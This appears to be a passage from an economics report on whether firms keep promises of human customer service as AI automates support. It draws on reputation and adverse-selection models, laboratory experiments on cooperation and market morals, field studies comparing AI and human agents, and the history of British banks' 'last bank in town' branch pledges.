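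Software could also weaken reputation, because an AI agent can take on many more customers without anyone hiring staff. According to Klein and Leffler, firms are unlikely to rely on reputation when a cheat can greatly expand its sales at little extra cost. At a 5% interest rate, though, their condition for a workable premium fails only if cheating lets a firm increase its output more than twentyfold. An established insurer could hardly find that many customers, but a new online company that falsely advertises human help might.

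Advertising can make a promise more believable. A company that runs expensive advertisements about its friendly staff recovers the expense only if customers keep trusting it for years. Customers who see the advertisements can therefore infer that the company expects future profits that it would put at risk by breaking the promise.

Reputation still tends to support lower quality than well-informed customers would get. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, attributes this to delay, since a firm pays for good service now and customers reward it later. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, is more hopeful, arguing that better firms end up with more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied, even when customers judge quality imperfectly after using a product. A minimum standard can also help by limiting how far a cheating firm can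 cut quality. In the example above, requiring every firm to provide service costing at least £14 would halve the necessary premium, to 60p, but people who wanted the £8 version could no longer buy it.

### When dropping the people pays

The break-even point is easier to see with a whole company. Suppose a firm has a million customers, each worth £50 a year before the cost of customer service. Its human team costs £2 million a year plus £6 per contact, while AI would cost £1 per contact. The last column shows how many customers the firm could lose before dropping the team cost more than it saved.

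| Contacts a year | Cost with people | Human cost per contact | Saving from AI | Break-even loss of customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | £8.0 million | £8 | £7.0 million | 14% |
| 500,000 | £5.0 million | £10 | £4.5 million | 9% |
| 100,000 | £2.6 million | £26 | £2.5 million | 5% |

As customers move to the app, the helpline's cost per contact more than triples, and a manager who judges it by that figure may want to close it. Yet the pledge now costs the firm £2.5 million a year instead of £7 million, and losing only one customer in twenty would cancel the saving from dropping it.

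That advantage disappears if the firm loses customers as well as calls. If the numbers of customers and calls both halve, the bottom row's saving falls only to £2.25 million, because the £2 million fixed cost remains. The break-even loss rises from 5% to 9%. It is therefore harder for a small firm to keep a pledge than for a large one whose customers call equally often.

The calls that remain may also be harder. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that people who took over chats beyond the AI's abilities matched the quality of fully human chats but needed more time. They were much less effective once a customer had become upset with the AI. If harder calls doubled the human cost per call to £12, the saving in the bottom row would be £3.1 million and the break-even loss about 6%, so the pledge would still cost much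 less than when everyone called.

A larger problem is that most customers might never notice that the human staff are gone. People usually choose an insurer or a phone company by price and learn what its helpline is like only when something goes wrong. Suppose each contact comes from a different customer and only callers discover the change. With a million contacts, the firm would break even on the change if 14% of callers left; with 100,000, it would break even if half did. As fewer people call, the pledge becomes cheaper to keep but also easier to break unnoticed, unless callers complain publicly or many customers value the helpline without using it.

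### Attracting the customers who cost the most

A firm known for human help may attract people who need a lot of it. For example, a phone company might include human support in its fee and pay £8 for each call. If a fifth of its customers call five times a year and the rest call once every four years, support costs £40 a year for each frequent caller and £2 for each of the others. Spread evenly, this adds £9.60 to every customer's annual bill. A rival without a helpline can charge less, so customers who seldom call have good reason to switch. If they all do, those who remain must each pay £40 a year for support.

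This follows the logic of Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*. In their model, customers know how likely they are to have an accident, but insurers cannot tell safe customers from risky ones. If everyone buys the same policy at an average price, a rival can offer slightly less cover for less money. Safe customers switch to the new policy, and the old one loses money because only risky customers remain. If the market settles, it must therefore have separate policies, with full cover at a high price for risky customers and partial cover for safe ones. Safe customers would buy full cover at a price that reflected their risk, but no insurer can offer it because risky customers would buy it too.

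In customer service, this means that people who seldom call might be unable to get good human support cheaply. For example, a company could offer them a low-cost plan limited to two calls a year, which would put off anyone who expected to need ten.

The comparison with insurance is loose, however. Rothschild and Stiglitz's insurers learn who is risky only after selling the policy, whereas a phone company can count calls and charge for each one. Frequent callers may also be good customers in other ways, perhaps because they run a business and buy more services. Customers who haven't called in years may still want a person to answer if a thief empties their account, and the firm loses them only if the price difference exceeds the value they place on that reassurance.

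### Human help as a paid extra

A company that does not know which customers need human help can let them sort themselves. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) explains, in its account of the work behind that year's economics prize, that a poorly informed firm can learn about its customers by offering them a menu of contracts. Cheap automated service with an optional human helpline would be one such menu.

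Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko revisited the 1976 insurance model some forty years later and reached a result much like this. They let firms and customers choose what information to disclose, and found that the market always reaches an equilibrium. Everyone buys the same basic policy, designed to suit low-risk customers, and high-risk customers buy extra cover at a price that reflects their own risk. The equivalent in customer service would be AI for everyone, with people who need more help paying the full cost of that help.

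A tier with human service could be expensive for subscribers. In the bottom row of the company example, the £2.6 million human team costs £2.60 per customer when a million customers share the bill. If the same 100,000 calls come from 50,000 people and only they subscribe to a human tier, each must pay £52 a year, which is more than the company earns from an average customer before service costs. Many would refuse, raising the price further for the rest. A paid tier may therefore need rich customers or a firm willing to subsidise it.

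Sebastian Siemiatkowski, the head of the payments company Klarna, said on a podcast that AI would be the cheap service everyone gets and human contact the "VIP experience", Customer Experience Dive reported. But he also said that Klarna should offer a person to everyone who wants one, so it isn't clear whether "VIP" means that customers will have to pay. ITPro's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski might be calming his tone on AI replacement* warned of a "two-tier nightmare". If a company has promised human help to all its customers, charging for it would narrow that promise, even if the people who paid got better service than before.

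### Whether ownership makes a difference

In these models, whether a firm keeps its promises depends partly on what its owners count as a gain and how long they will wait for it. Klein and Leffler assume that managers want only to maximise the firm's wealth, and suggest consumer cooperatives as one alternative to relying on reputation. Customers own a cooperative or mutual, so any money it saves by breaking a promise to them belongs to them.

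Take the company with 100,000 contacts again. Suppose that each customer values access to a person at £4 a year, but that switching is inconvenient enough that only 3% would leave if the helpline closed. A company run for outside shareholders would close it, because it would save £2.5 million and lose £1.5 million from departing customers. That calculation leaves out the loss to customers who stay. A mutual run for its members would count that loss and keep the helpline, since closure would save each member £2.50 but remove access they value at £4.

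Mutuals still face competition, though. Members can move their savings to a bank that pays more interest, and a good helpline may attract costly customers to a mutual just as it would to any other company. Rothschild and Stiglitz treat mutual and shareholder-owned insurers alike, because in both, each policy adds to or subtracts from the money available for the owners. The managers of a large mutual may also follow their own preferences if few members vote. Nationwide, the British building society known for its branch promise, belongs to its members and is an obvious test of the theory.

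A family that expects to own a firm for generations may accept a lower return. In the earlier example, lowering the interest rate from 10% to 5% would halve the premium needed to keep the firm honest, from £1.20 to 60p. The owners may also keep a promise because they believe in it, which Klein and Leffler's assumptions rule out. But a family firm can still run short of cash, and heirs can sell it.

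It is harder to predict whether listed companies will keep such a pledge. Rothschild and Stiglitz mention a widely held but, they say, only vaguely supported view that shareholders replace managers who do not maximise expected profit. If that is right, a listed company will drop a pledge that loses money, however sincerely its chief executive made it, but will keep one that protects a valuable reputation, provided investors can see the reputation as clearly as the payroll. A listed company also usually has no planned final year, unlike an investment fund that buys a firm to sell it within five years.

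## Experiments on restraint, competition and the demand for human contact

Experiments can measure how long people continue to show restraint when it costs them money, and whether customers will give anything up to deal with a person. Economists have studied restraint for decades, mostly with students in laboratories. There is less evidence on customers' choices, and much of it dates from the past two years.

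### Why cooperation fades

In a public-goods game, each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a shared project that benefits everyone. Contributions tend to fall as players repeat the game. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (2009), Fischbacher and Gächter tried to find out why, using 140 students in Zurich. Each member of a group of four received 20 tokens, and every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four. If all of them gave everything, each ended with 32 tokens, but a student who gave nothing while the other three gave everything ended with 44.

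In one part of the experiment, the students filled in a table showing how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. In another part, they played ten rounds, joining a new group each time so that nobody could build a reputation. The tables showed that 55% of the students were conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more, and 23% were free riders, who give nothing regardless of what others give. In the ten rounds, contributions began at about 8 tokens and fell in all six sessions, by roughly 0.6 tokens a round.

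The decline came from conditional cooperators as well as free riders, because most conditional cooperators wanted to give somewhat less than the others. On average they planned to give about 1 token plus 0.43 for each token the others gave. If everyone followed that rule and expected the others to give what they gave in the previous round, contributions would drop from 8 tokens to 4.4, then to 2.8, and settle at about 1.7. The students' contributions fell more slowly because they revised their expectations gradually and gave more than they had planned. When Fischbacher and Gächter simulated players who matched the others exactly, contributions stayed at 8.

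Insurers' spending on human staff could decline in the same way. Suppose each insurer spends 90% of what its rivals spent the year before. After ten years they would all be spending about 35% of the original amount, without any of them having to break the wording of its pledge. They would reach nominal compliance more gradually than through the sudden exits in the five-firm example, and outsiders would find the change harder to spot. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a student's contribution went mostly to the other players, while a helpline benefits the insurer's own customers, who can reward the insurer for it.

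Fischbacher and Gächter also cite an earlier finding by the economist James Andreoni that cooperation resumed when the experimenter restarted the game. Renewing a dated pledge might have a similar effect, provided the firms still have the staff to honour it.

Punishment can also stop the decline. When players in an experiment that Fehr and Gächter published in 2000 could pay to reduce one another's earnings, contributions no longer collapsed. An insurer cannot fine a rival for closing its helpline, so any punishment has to come from customers.

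Bartling, Valero and colleagues (2022) ran three laboratory experiments for *Public Discourse and Socially Responsible Market Behavior*. They found that public discussion generally made market participants behave more responsibly, because they came to expect that others supported such behaviour. The effect was weaker when people could opt out of the discussion, as firms can with a voluntary industry charter. Direct coordination between rivals had less effect in *Can Collaboration Promote Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2024), where competing firms could agree on whether to sell a responsible product but still set their own prices. Only pairs of firms that cared little about others used this option, and they did so to differentiate their products. The share of responsible products did not change significantly across the whole sample.

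### More sellers, less restraint

Repeated-game theory predicts that restraint usually gets harder as the number of firms grows. Experimenters test this by having sellers choose how much to produce. The sellers earn more as a group if they all limit output to keep the price high, but each one gains by producing extra. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports that Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) found more restraint in pairs of sellers than in groups of four. It also describes later tests. One found that restraint increased when the number of sellers fell from six to four and again from four to two. Another found no statistically significant difference between pairs and groups of three in its sample of managers.

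Restraint can also take many rounds to develop. In an experiment by Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2015), groups of two or three sellers competed fiercely for the first 25 to 50 rounds but slowly learned to hold back over 1,200 rounds. Short experiments may therefore understate how well restraint would hold among a few firms that have competed for decades.

All these sellers showed restraint at the buyers' expense. The experiments test whether rivals can sustain restraint that raises their joint profits, which is only part of what a pledge of human access requires.

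### When decency costs more

In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) created a laboratory market with two products, both worth 50 points to a buyer. One cost nothing to make but took 60 points from a bystander. The other cost 10 points to make and harmed nobody. In the basic version, six sellers chose a product and a price, five buyers picked in turn, and the group repeated this for 24 rounds. If everyone had cared only about money, nobody would have traded the harmless product.

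Bartling and Weber first described the Swiss sessions in a 2013 working paper of the same title. Buyers in these sessions chose the harmless product in 44% of purchases, and that share did not fall significantly over time. They paid an average of 2.7 points more for it in the first six rounds and 4.8 points more in the last six. With eight sellers instead of six, prices fell and the harmless product's share was 54%, though the increase could be due to chance. Stiffer competition did not drive out the harmless product, which gives some support to the idea that a market can divide between cheaper and better products.

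But even in the last rounds, the responsible sellers recovered less than half of their extra cost of 10 points, so they earned about 5 points less per sale than they would have by selling the harmful product at its usual price. The difference was about 1.30 Swiss francs, in a session that paid an average of 42.50. A company cannot make that sacrifice on every customer for years. In Shapiro's account of reputation, customers have to cover the whole extra cost and a little more.

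Buyers were also less careful when they had to look for information. In two other versions, they saw only the prices unless they clicked to find out which products were harmful. They clicked 73% of the time when it was free and 42% of the time when it cost one point, and the harmless product's share was about 40% in both versions. Clicking always revealed the truth, but a loan applicant has no equally reliable way to find out whether an officer really read the file.

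The result also varied by country. Bartling, Weber and Yao found significantly more harmful production in Chinese markets than in Swiss ones, although participants in the two countries showed similar concern for others when they made decisions outside a market. In another laboratory market, Bartling, Valero and Weber found that higher consumer incomes increased the share of responsible purchases. If human service works the same way, demand for it would weaken in a recession, when firms are most eager to cut costs.

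A better-known experiment suggested that markets do erode morals. In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) offered people 10 euros to let a mouse die, and 46% of those who decided alone accepted. In another version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split 20 euros, and the mouse died if they agreed. Over ten rounds, 72% of sellers accepted 10 euros or less at least once. In a market with more traders, the price that sellers demanded fell to 5 euros (Legal Planet, *On our reading list*, 2013).

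Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, pointed out that this compared a single decision made alone with ten rounds of trading. They repeated the experiment with a different harm, the loss of a 60-franc donation for a leprosy patient's surgery, and varied the number of rounds separately from whether people decided alone or traded. The table shows the share of people who accepted 10 francs or less at least once.

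| Setting | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41% | 69% |
| Bargaining in a market | 42% | 75% |

Repetition made a significant difference, but the market did not. In the ten-round versions, the share of people who gave in stayed about the same from round to round, so they were not becoming steadily more selfish, but they had ten chances to give in. More than half of those who decided alone changed their price at least once, and when Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir used each person's median decision instead of the lowest, about 57% gave in under either setting. This is worrying for open-ended pledges, because a company reviews its costs every year, and after one weak year it may close a helpline that would be expensive to reopen.

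### When any seller can serve everyone

In the markets that Falk and Szech and their critics studied, each participant could trade only one unit at a time, so a ruthless seller could not take over. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman varied that limit in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*. Their traders made money by cancelling donations for measles vaccines. With one unit each, or with three units each in a proportionally larger market, traders gave up only some of their scruples. When any trader could serve the entire market, the volume of trade was statistically indistinguishable from what purely selfish traders would produce. In that market, 83% of participants attempted trades that did comparatively large harm for almost no personal gain, against 16% in the one-unit market.

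These traders rated the trades about as inappropriate as traders in the other markets did, so they had not persuaded themselves that the trades were acceptable. The main cause was what Ziegler and colleagues call the replacement logic, the belief that someone else will make the trade if you don't. To check whether a ruthless minority was responsible, the researchers formed groups of people with close to average moral preferences, and trade in those groups was just as selfish. Traders also became more active when the experimenters gave them reason to believe that many others were active.

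Automated service is closer to the unrestricted market, because software lets a firm take on customers without hiring. But the replacement logic applies to some promises more than others. If an insurer keeps its helpline while every rival automates, its own customers can still reach a person, so its restraint makes a difference. The logic applies more strongly to a promise that protects outsiders, because a rival may cause the same harm anyway. An insurer can also advertise its helpline and charge for it, whereas traders in the experiment had no harmless product to sell instead.

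One experiment is weak evidence about competition in general. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked 45 research teams to design their own tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour, then ran them all with 18,123 participants in total. On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The true effect varied between designs by far more than that average. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. About half of the designs concerned cheating or deception, which is more relevant to a firm that might secretly break a pledge than to one that openly withdraws it.

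### What laboratory sellers leave out

Most of the sellers in these experiments were students who played for an hour or two with small sums. A company with a well-known brand has much more to lose if customers catch it cheating, so the experiments may understate how well promises hold up. They may also overstate it, because a student who sells the harmless product gives up only their own money, while a chief executive has to justify the same choice to shareholders.

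Companies also have options that the games do not allow. Bartling and Weber's sellers had to choose between two fixed products, whereas a real insurer can drift over several years into keeping its promise in name only. An experiment with two clearly labelled products cannot show how customers would respond to that gradual change.

Ziegler and colleagues cite Engelmann, Friedrichsen and Kübler (2018), who found that people's moral behaviour in laboratory markets correlated with their real choices of the kind those markets were meant to represent. This supports using the games to study consumers, but provides little evidence about how boards of directors behave.

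### Whether people choose a person

Most customers in Gartner's survey called access to a person essential, but field experiments are more informative because the participants have something at stake.

In 2019, Luo, Tong and colleagues published *Machines vs. Humans*, a field experiment in which chatbots made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. When customers did not know they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosing the chatbot's identity at the start reduced purchases by about 80%. But an unexpected sales call is easy to end, and someone who needs help with a blocked card has more reason to stay on the line.

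More recent results differ. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned applicants for real jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still employed after 30 days, which professional recruiters had not expected. Applicants rated both kinds of interview similarly, and 78% of those given a choice picked the AI.

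*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of hiring systems, reports 67,056 eligible applications, of which 53,660 went directly to either a human or the AI. That leaves a large group, about 13,400, in which applicants could choose. But all the jobs were entry-level customer service positions in the Philippines, as ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025) notes. Applicants may also have chosen the interviewer they thought would give them a better chance, rather than the one whose company they preferred. In their 2026 version, Jabarian and Henkel attribute the AI's advantage to interviews that were more consistent but still responded to what each applicant said.

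Many job applicants drop out when no interviewer is there to respond to them. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) studied 3,296 applicants for technology jobs in the United States. Some were invited to record answers to set questions with no interviewer present, others were invited to a live online interview, and a control group had no interview at this stage. Compared with the control group, recorded interviews reduced the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points, and live interviews reduced it by 17. Those figures imply that about 85% of the control group continued, compared with 68% of the live group and 40% of the recorded group. The live group had only 94 people, so its figure could be off by nine or ten points. The recorded format also deterred some of the best-qualified applicants.

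In a separate experiment, Avery and colleagues found that people thought recorded interviews were less fair and assumed they would face more competitors. So these applicants gave up a chance at a job partly because of what the format suggested about the employer. Customers may draw similar conclusions about a company from a clumsy phone menu. Together, the two hiring experiments suggest that people object more to having nobody respond to them than to having a machine respond, although the countries and jobs were different.

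*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether people will pay extra simply because a human was involved. Across three studies with 1,025 Americans, some participants designed simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent, while an AI designed other games on its own. Consumers stated what they would pay to play each game instead of a basic version, under rules that rewarded honest answers. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. Games by professional designers and other creative workers also did worse than the AI's.

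Telling consumers who had designed a game did not measurably change how much more they offered for the AI's games. Across the studies, they offered 6.8 cents more when they did not know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did. They had noticed the information, correctly recalling the designer of 93% of the games. Without it, they could not tell which games the AI had designed.

This weakens the case for a pledge whose only appeal is the idea of a human touch. But playing a finished game for a minute is different from asking someone for help. A caller may want a person for practical reasons, for instance because an employee can make an exception to a rule. All the human designers also worked with an AI, so the experiment could not show what people would pay for something made without one.

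Both amateurs and professionals overestimated how much their work was worth compared with the AI's. Before seeing the AI's ideas, amateurs expected their games to be worth 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals expected theirs to be worth 17 cents more. These errors and the recruiters' mistaken forecasts give companies a reason to test what customers will pay for human service before promising it indefinitely.

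These experiments cannot establish that the preference for people is disappearing as AI improves, because a sales call in 2019 differs in too many ways from a job interview or a computer game. The 2019 chatbot matched proficient staff until customers knew what it was, so poor performance was not the obvious problem. If unfamiliarity or distrust caused the fall in sales, better software alone might not have prevented it, though years of using AI every day might have. To find out whether the preference is fading, researchers would need to repeat one experiment as the technology changes, with similar customers and the same kind of request.

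A direct test of a human-access pledge would also have to measure how much customers will pay to reach a person. For example, a phone company could offer randomly chosen customers a guaranteed human helpline at £1, £2 or £4 a month, and let others choose between an instant answer from AI and a ten-minute wait for an employee. By following both groups for a year or two, it could compare what they paid with the extra cost of human support and count how many left the company after a bad experience with the AI.

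## Bank branches: promises broken and promises kept

Nobody has run that test on phone customers, but for more than twenty years banks have been promising to keep branches open, and anyone can check whether a branch is still there. The best-documented promises come from Britain. Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) abandoned an open-ended pledge after about four years, while Nationwide has made a series of pledges with end dates and has so far kept them.

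### Why branches spread and then closed

For most of the twentieth century, a bank that wanted more deposits opened more branches, because people banked near their home or work. Telephone, internet and then mobile banking made deposits depend less on branches. Britain had around 21,600 bank and building society branches in 1986 and fewer than 6,900 by 2024, according to House of Lords Library figures cited in the Countryside Alliance's *Provision of face to face banking services in rural areas* (2026). Banks confirmed more than 400 further closures in 2025. Wilson, in *NatWest to close 39 bank branches in 2026*, counts another 240 due this year, which would leave fewer than 6,300.

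The consumer group Which? seems to use a narrower definition of a branch. Credit Connect's *Over a third of bank branches closed in five years* (2019) gives its starting count as 9,803 branches in January 2015. Which? had recorded 6,561 closures by September 2025, a figure Nationwide (2025) quotes in its own publicity. By this count, Britain lost two-thirds of its branches in under eleven years.

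American banks kept adding branches until the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, and they have closed a smaller share since. The number of US branches fell about 12%, from 86,756 in June 2019, according to S&P Global, to a little over 76,000 in June 2025, according to the FDIC, the federal agency that insures deposits.

### The last bank in town

RBS, which also owned NatWest, published a customer charter in 2010, two years after British taxpayers rescued it. A blog post, *NatWest Customer Charter ad banned by ASA*, quotes the ninth pledge, to "stay open for business if we are the last bank in town". In the same sentence, the bank said it would consider a range of options for keeping a local banking service available. Most people would take the quoted words as a promise to keep the branch, but the rest of the sentence allowed the bank to replace it with a lesser service.

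NatWest advertised the promise on television, using its branch in Knott End-on-Sea, a Lancashire village of about 5,000 people. Finextra's *NatWest shuts down branch it pledged to keep open forever* quotes the employee in the advert as promising to provide banking services "forever if we're the last bank in town". Other reports have "wherever" instead of "forever", so "forever" may be a mistake, but neither version gave an end date.

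The first public dispute came in February 2012, when the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), Britain's advertising regulator, banned two of the adverts. A councillor and the Campaign for Community Banking Services had complained that NatWest had closed the last bank branch in Farsley, Yorkshire. According to The Drum's *RBS ad banned over misleading claims* (2012), RBS replied that it had promised only "banking services", which people in Farsley could get at its Pudsey branch, just over a mile and a half away. It also denied having promised anything about opening hours. The regulator found the claim misleading because, even on RBS's narrow reading of the promise, the bank had not continued to provide banking services in Farsley.

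The Independent's *Bank TV ads banned for misleading viewers* describes a similar closure in Bettyhill, on the north coast of Scotland, where the nearest alternative was presumably much further away than Pudsey. RBS disagreed with the ruling, saying it was serving 168 places that other banks had left, and did not drop the pledge. Derek French, who ran the community banking campaign, said the bank improved and confirmed the criteria in March 2012, a month after the ban.

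Two years later, in April 2014, RBS abandoned the promise and announced that it would close 44 of its roughly 2,000 branches, including 14 that were the last in town. According to Retail Banker International, the bank said that branch transactions had fallen by 30% since 2010, and that many of the last branches in town opened for only a few hours a week and had one or two customers an hour. It said customers could use the Post Office, a mobile branch, the telephone or the app instead. RBS denied breaking its promise, but its figures explain only why it wanted to close the branches. The hourly figure accounts for short opening times but leaves out people who had stopped going because their branch was usually shut.

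The change affected far more than the 14 branches being closed. Read (2014), in *RBS has shown once again that it doesn't give a stuff*, quotes French as saying that 247 communities had lost their protection, since the bank alone would now judge each case "on its merits". RBS had spoken of 168 places in early 2012, so its commitment may have grown by nearly half in two years. The revised criteria could explain some of that increase, and the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing. But whenever a rival's departure left RBS as the last bank in a town, RBS had one more branch that it had promised not to close.

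That gave rivals a reason to leave first. Cavaglieri, in *Are banks playing fair when closing the last branch in town?*, argued that a legal ban on closing a town's last branch could likewise make banks race to close their branches before one became the last.

French also warned in 2014 that similar pledges by Lloyds and Barclays were at risk when they came up for review. Lloyds' pledge protected 189 branches, while Barclays' was smaller and informal. By 2020, Bank of Scotland, which belongs to Lloyds, was planning to close the last branch in Balfron, near Stirling. If one bank dropped its pledge and another followed, that would fit the unraveling hypothesis, but it would also fit falling demand, because both banks' customers were moving to mobile banking during those years.

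NatWest announced the closure of the Knott End branch in June 2015. It said traffic there had fallen by 21% since 2011, less than the 30% fall in transactions that RBS had reported across its branches over slightly different years. In *NatWest pledged five years ago it wouldn't close the last bank*, Read (2015) expected more such closures as the state-owned bank cut costs and pursued profits. The village kept a cash machine and could use the Post Office.

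### The Scottish closures

Members of the UK Parliament questioned RBS in 2018 about its plan to close 62 branches in Scotland. The union Unite accused the bank of breaking its 2010 promise. RBS said that branch use had fallen by 40% since 2014, while mobile transactions had risen by 73%. If that 40% was in addition to the 30% fall by 2014, branch use had fallen by 58% in about eight years. Because a branch's costs are mostly fixed, the cost per visit would have more than doubled.

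Les Matheson, the executive responsible for the branches, told Parliament's Scottish Affairs Committee that the closures would save £9.5 million, in a business with costs of a little over £4 billion. He argued that this showed the bank was responding to customers and not trying to save money. The committee concluded from the same figure that RBS could easily afford to keep the branches, especially as it had just reported a quarterly profit of £792 million, and called on the bank to halt the programme.

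The saving is only about £153,000 a branch, and the total is 0.24% of costs. But RBS and NatWest have closed more than 1,500 branches since 2015. At £153,000 a year each, those closures would save around £230 million a year, nearly 6% of the costs Matheson mentioned. The actual saving may be higher, because branches in large towns probably cost more to run than rural Scottish ones. The whole programme is therefore large enough to be about money, even though each round of closures can look too small.

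After the first hearing, RBS agreed to keep ten of the branches open until the end of 2018. Eight of them were the last bank in their town and more than nine miles from the next RBS branch. A branch might survive if it attracted more transactions and "viable new income". An independent reviewer would assess the branches, and RBS would make the final decision. But some branches had very short opening hours, and the bank described no support beyond maintaining staff numbers. The committee worried that RBS was setting them up to fail.

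One customer said in a survey that the bank had closed its branch in Bonnybridge, then the one in Denny, and now planned to close the one in Bannockburn. Bonnybridge was one of 14 branches on the 2014 list that were the last in their town. RBS said it had made the 2018 round large partly to avoid having to keep moving the same people. Its chief executive, Ross McEwan, added that the bank would hold no more closure reviews in Scotland until at least 2020.

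### An earlier promise and an industry code

An earlier dispute than the one over RBS involved National Australia Bank, which then owned Clydesdale and Yorkshire banks in Britain. EG, a property magazine, reported that the bank was closing 31 branches and that the union Amicus had accused it of breaking a three-year-old promise to keep open any branch that was the "last bank in town". The dispute took place before 2007, when Amicus merged into Unite. Amicus was fighting the closures, so it was not a neutral source, but if it was right, the promise lasted no longer than RBS's.

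In August 2017, banks became subject to the Access to Banking Standard, an industry code supervised by the Lending Standards Board. It covers how a bank closes a branch but lets the bank decide whether to close it. The bank must tell affected customers at least 12 weeks in advance, publish an assessment of the likely impact, and explain what other services are available nearby.

Banks did not reliably tell customers before closing a branch. Which? surveyed 5,116 of its members in May 2020, and among those who had recently lost a branch, only 53% said their bank had told them beforehand. Just 9% of respondents had read an impact assessment, and 55% had never heard of them. Cavaglieri also found that banks measured demand in different ways. Lloyds counted customers as regular if they had used the counter or a self-service machine in 11 of the past 12 months, while RBS required a visit every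 week for six months. A bank with a stricter definition will report fewer regular customers for the same branch.

HSBC, Lloyds, Santander, TSB, Virgin Money and the Co-operative Bank all told Which? that they had never reversed a closure decision. The Lending Standards Board could accept feedback from the public but could not offer a remedy. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5946418*, a NatWest customer argued that the figures used to justify a closure were skewed because the branch had begun shutting at 3.30pm.

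In November 2025, the Treasury minister Lucy Rigby still said decisions about branches were commercial ones for the banks (Parallel Parliament, *Bank Services*, 2025), though a government-backed review has since recommended legislation. Banks also now share premises called banking hubs. Which? counts 240, with another 40 planned. But each bank usually sends a representative on only one day a week, and most hubs close at weekends (Which?, *Bank branch closures*).

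### Nationwide's renewable promise

Nationwide introduced its Branch Promise in 2019 and has widened or extended it several times.

| Promise made | Runs until | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | May 2021 | At least one branch in each town or city that had one |
| 2023 | At least 2026 | Every branch |
| 2024 | Start of 2028 | Every branch, including those of Virgin Money, which Nationwide bought that October |
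| November 2025 | At least 2030 | All 696 branches: 605 Nationwide and 91 Virgin Money |

The first version of the promise allowed Nationwide to close a branch if it had another in the same town. This version evidently remained in force after May 2021, because Nationwide was still using its exceptions to justify closures in 2022 and early 2023. Which?'s *Nationwide makes high street bank branch closure pledge* reported around 650 branches in 2019, so Nationwide now has about 45 fewer under its own name. By Nationwide's account, none of those closures broke the promise. The 2023 version also has exceptions for events outside Nationwide's control, such as a landlord ending a lease.

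In autumn 2023, Nationwide ran adverts saying that, unlike the big banks, it was not closing its branches. The Advertising Standards Authority received 282 complaints, including one from Santander, and banned the adverts as misleading. It found that Nationwide had closed 20 branches in the previous 18 months and 152, a fifth of its network, in ten years. It also reasoned that because people rarely switch banks, they would expect the claim to hold long term, but Nationwide could start closing branches again in 2026. The regulator did accept that Nationwide had closed a smaller share of its network than any of its large competitors.

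Nationwide kept its promise but misled people about how much it had promised. By the time of the ruling, it had extended the promise to 2028, according to City A.M.'s *Nationwide branch ads starring Dominic West banned by watchdog as misleading*, and it changed the wording of its adverts to match.

The case also revealed that Nationwide had cut the opening hours of 88 branches. These opened three or four days a week, and their staff worked for its central contact service on the other days. Nationwide said that its research showed the cuts had little effect on customers and that it had never promised to maintain opening hours. RBS had said the same about hours in 2012. This is more than compliance in name only, since a branch that opens four days a week is still useful, but the promise would not stop Nationwide from cutting hours further.

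Nationwide gives both commercial and social reasons for keeping branches. In the year to September 2025, 11% more customers used them. A third of its new current accounts began in a branch, and the number started this way rose by 28%. Nationwide had the last branch in 133 towns and villages, up from 85 when it answered the regulator. In 33 of the 133, its branch had become the last one since January.

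If firms that keep their branches open pick up the customers of those that leave, each closure by a rival makes the promise cheaper to keep. Nationwide reports that at the 26 branches that became the last in town between January and September, current account openings rose by 29%, only one percentage point more than across all its branches. Cash machine use rose by 25% at the 26 branches, compared with 5% overall, and use by other banks' customers almost doubled. So when a rival left, many of its customers seem to have come to Nationwide for cash without moving their accounts.

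### Other promises with a date

In 2026 RBS made another promise about its branches, this time with a date, saying it would announce no more RBS closures until at least 2029. It announced six more RBS closures at the same time, and the promise does not cover NatWest branches, though the same group owns both. RBS had already closed 412 branches, or 74% of its network, between January 2015 and August 2019, so it had far fewer left to protect in 2026 than in 2010.

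McEwan's 2018 assurance about Scotland may have held. Which? counted 404 RBS branch closures from 2015 to January 2019 and 412 by that August. This is consistent with a pause in closures, although the figures do not separate Scotland from the rest of Britain.

A statement about a bank's current plans is a weaker commitment than a dated promise. HSBC said in 2019 that it had no further closures planned, but by 2020 it was closing 28 branches. Santander, which complained about Nationwide's adverts, had announced no closures for some months, but the law firm Lewis Silkin pointed out that it had not promised to refrain from them. Santander is closing 40 branches in 2026. Which?'s *Santander to close 40 branches in 2026* reports the bank's explanation that customers now make 96% of their transactions digitally.

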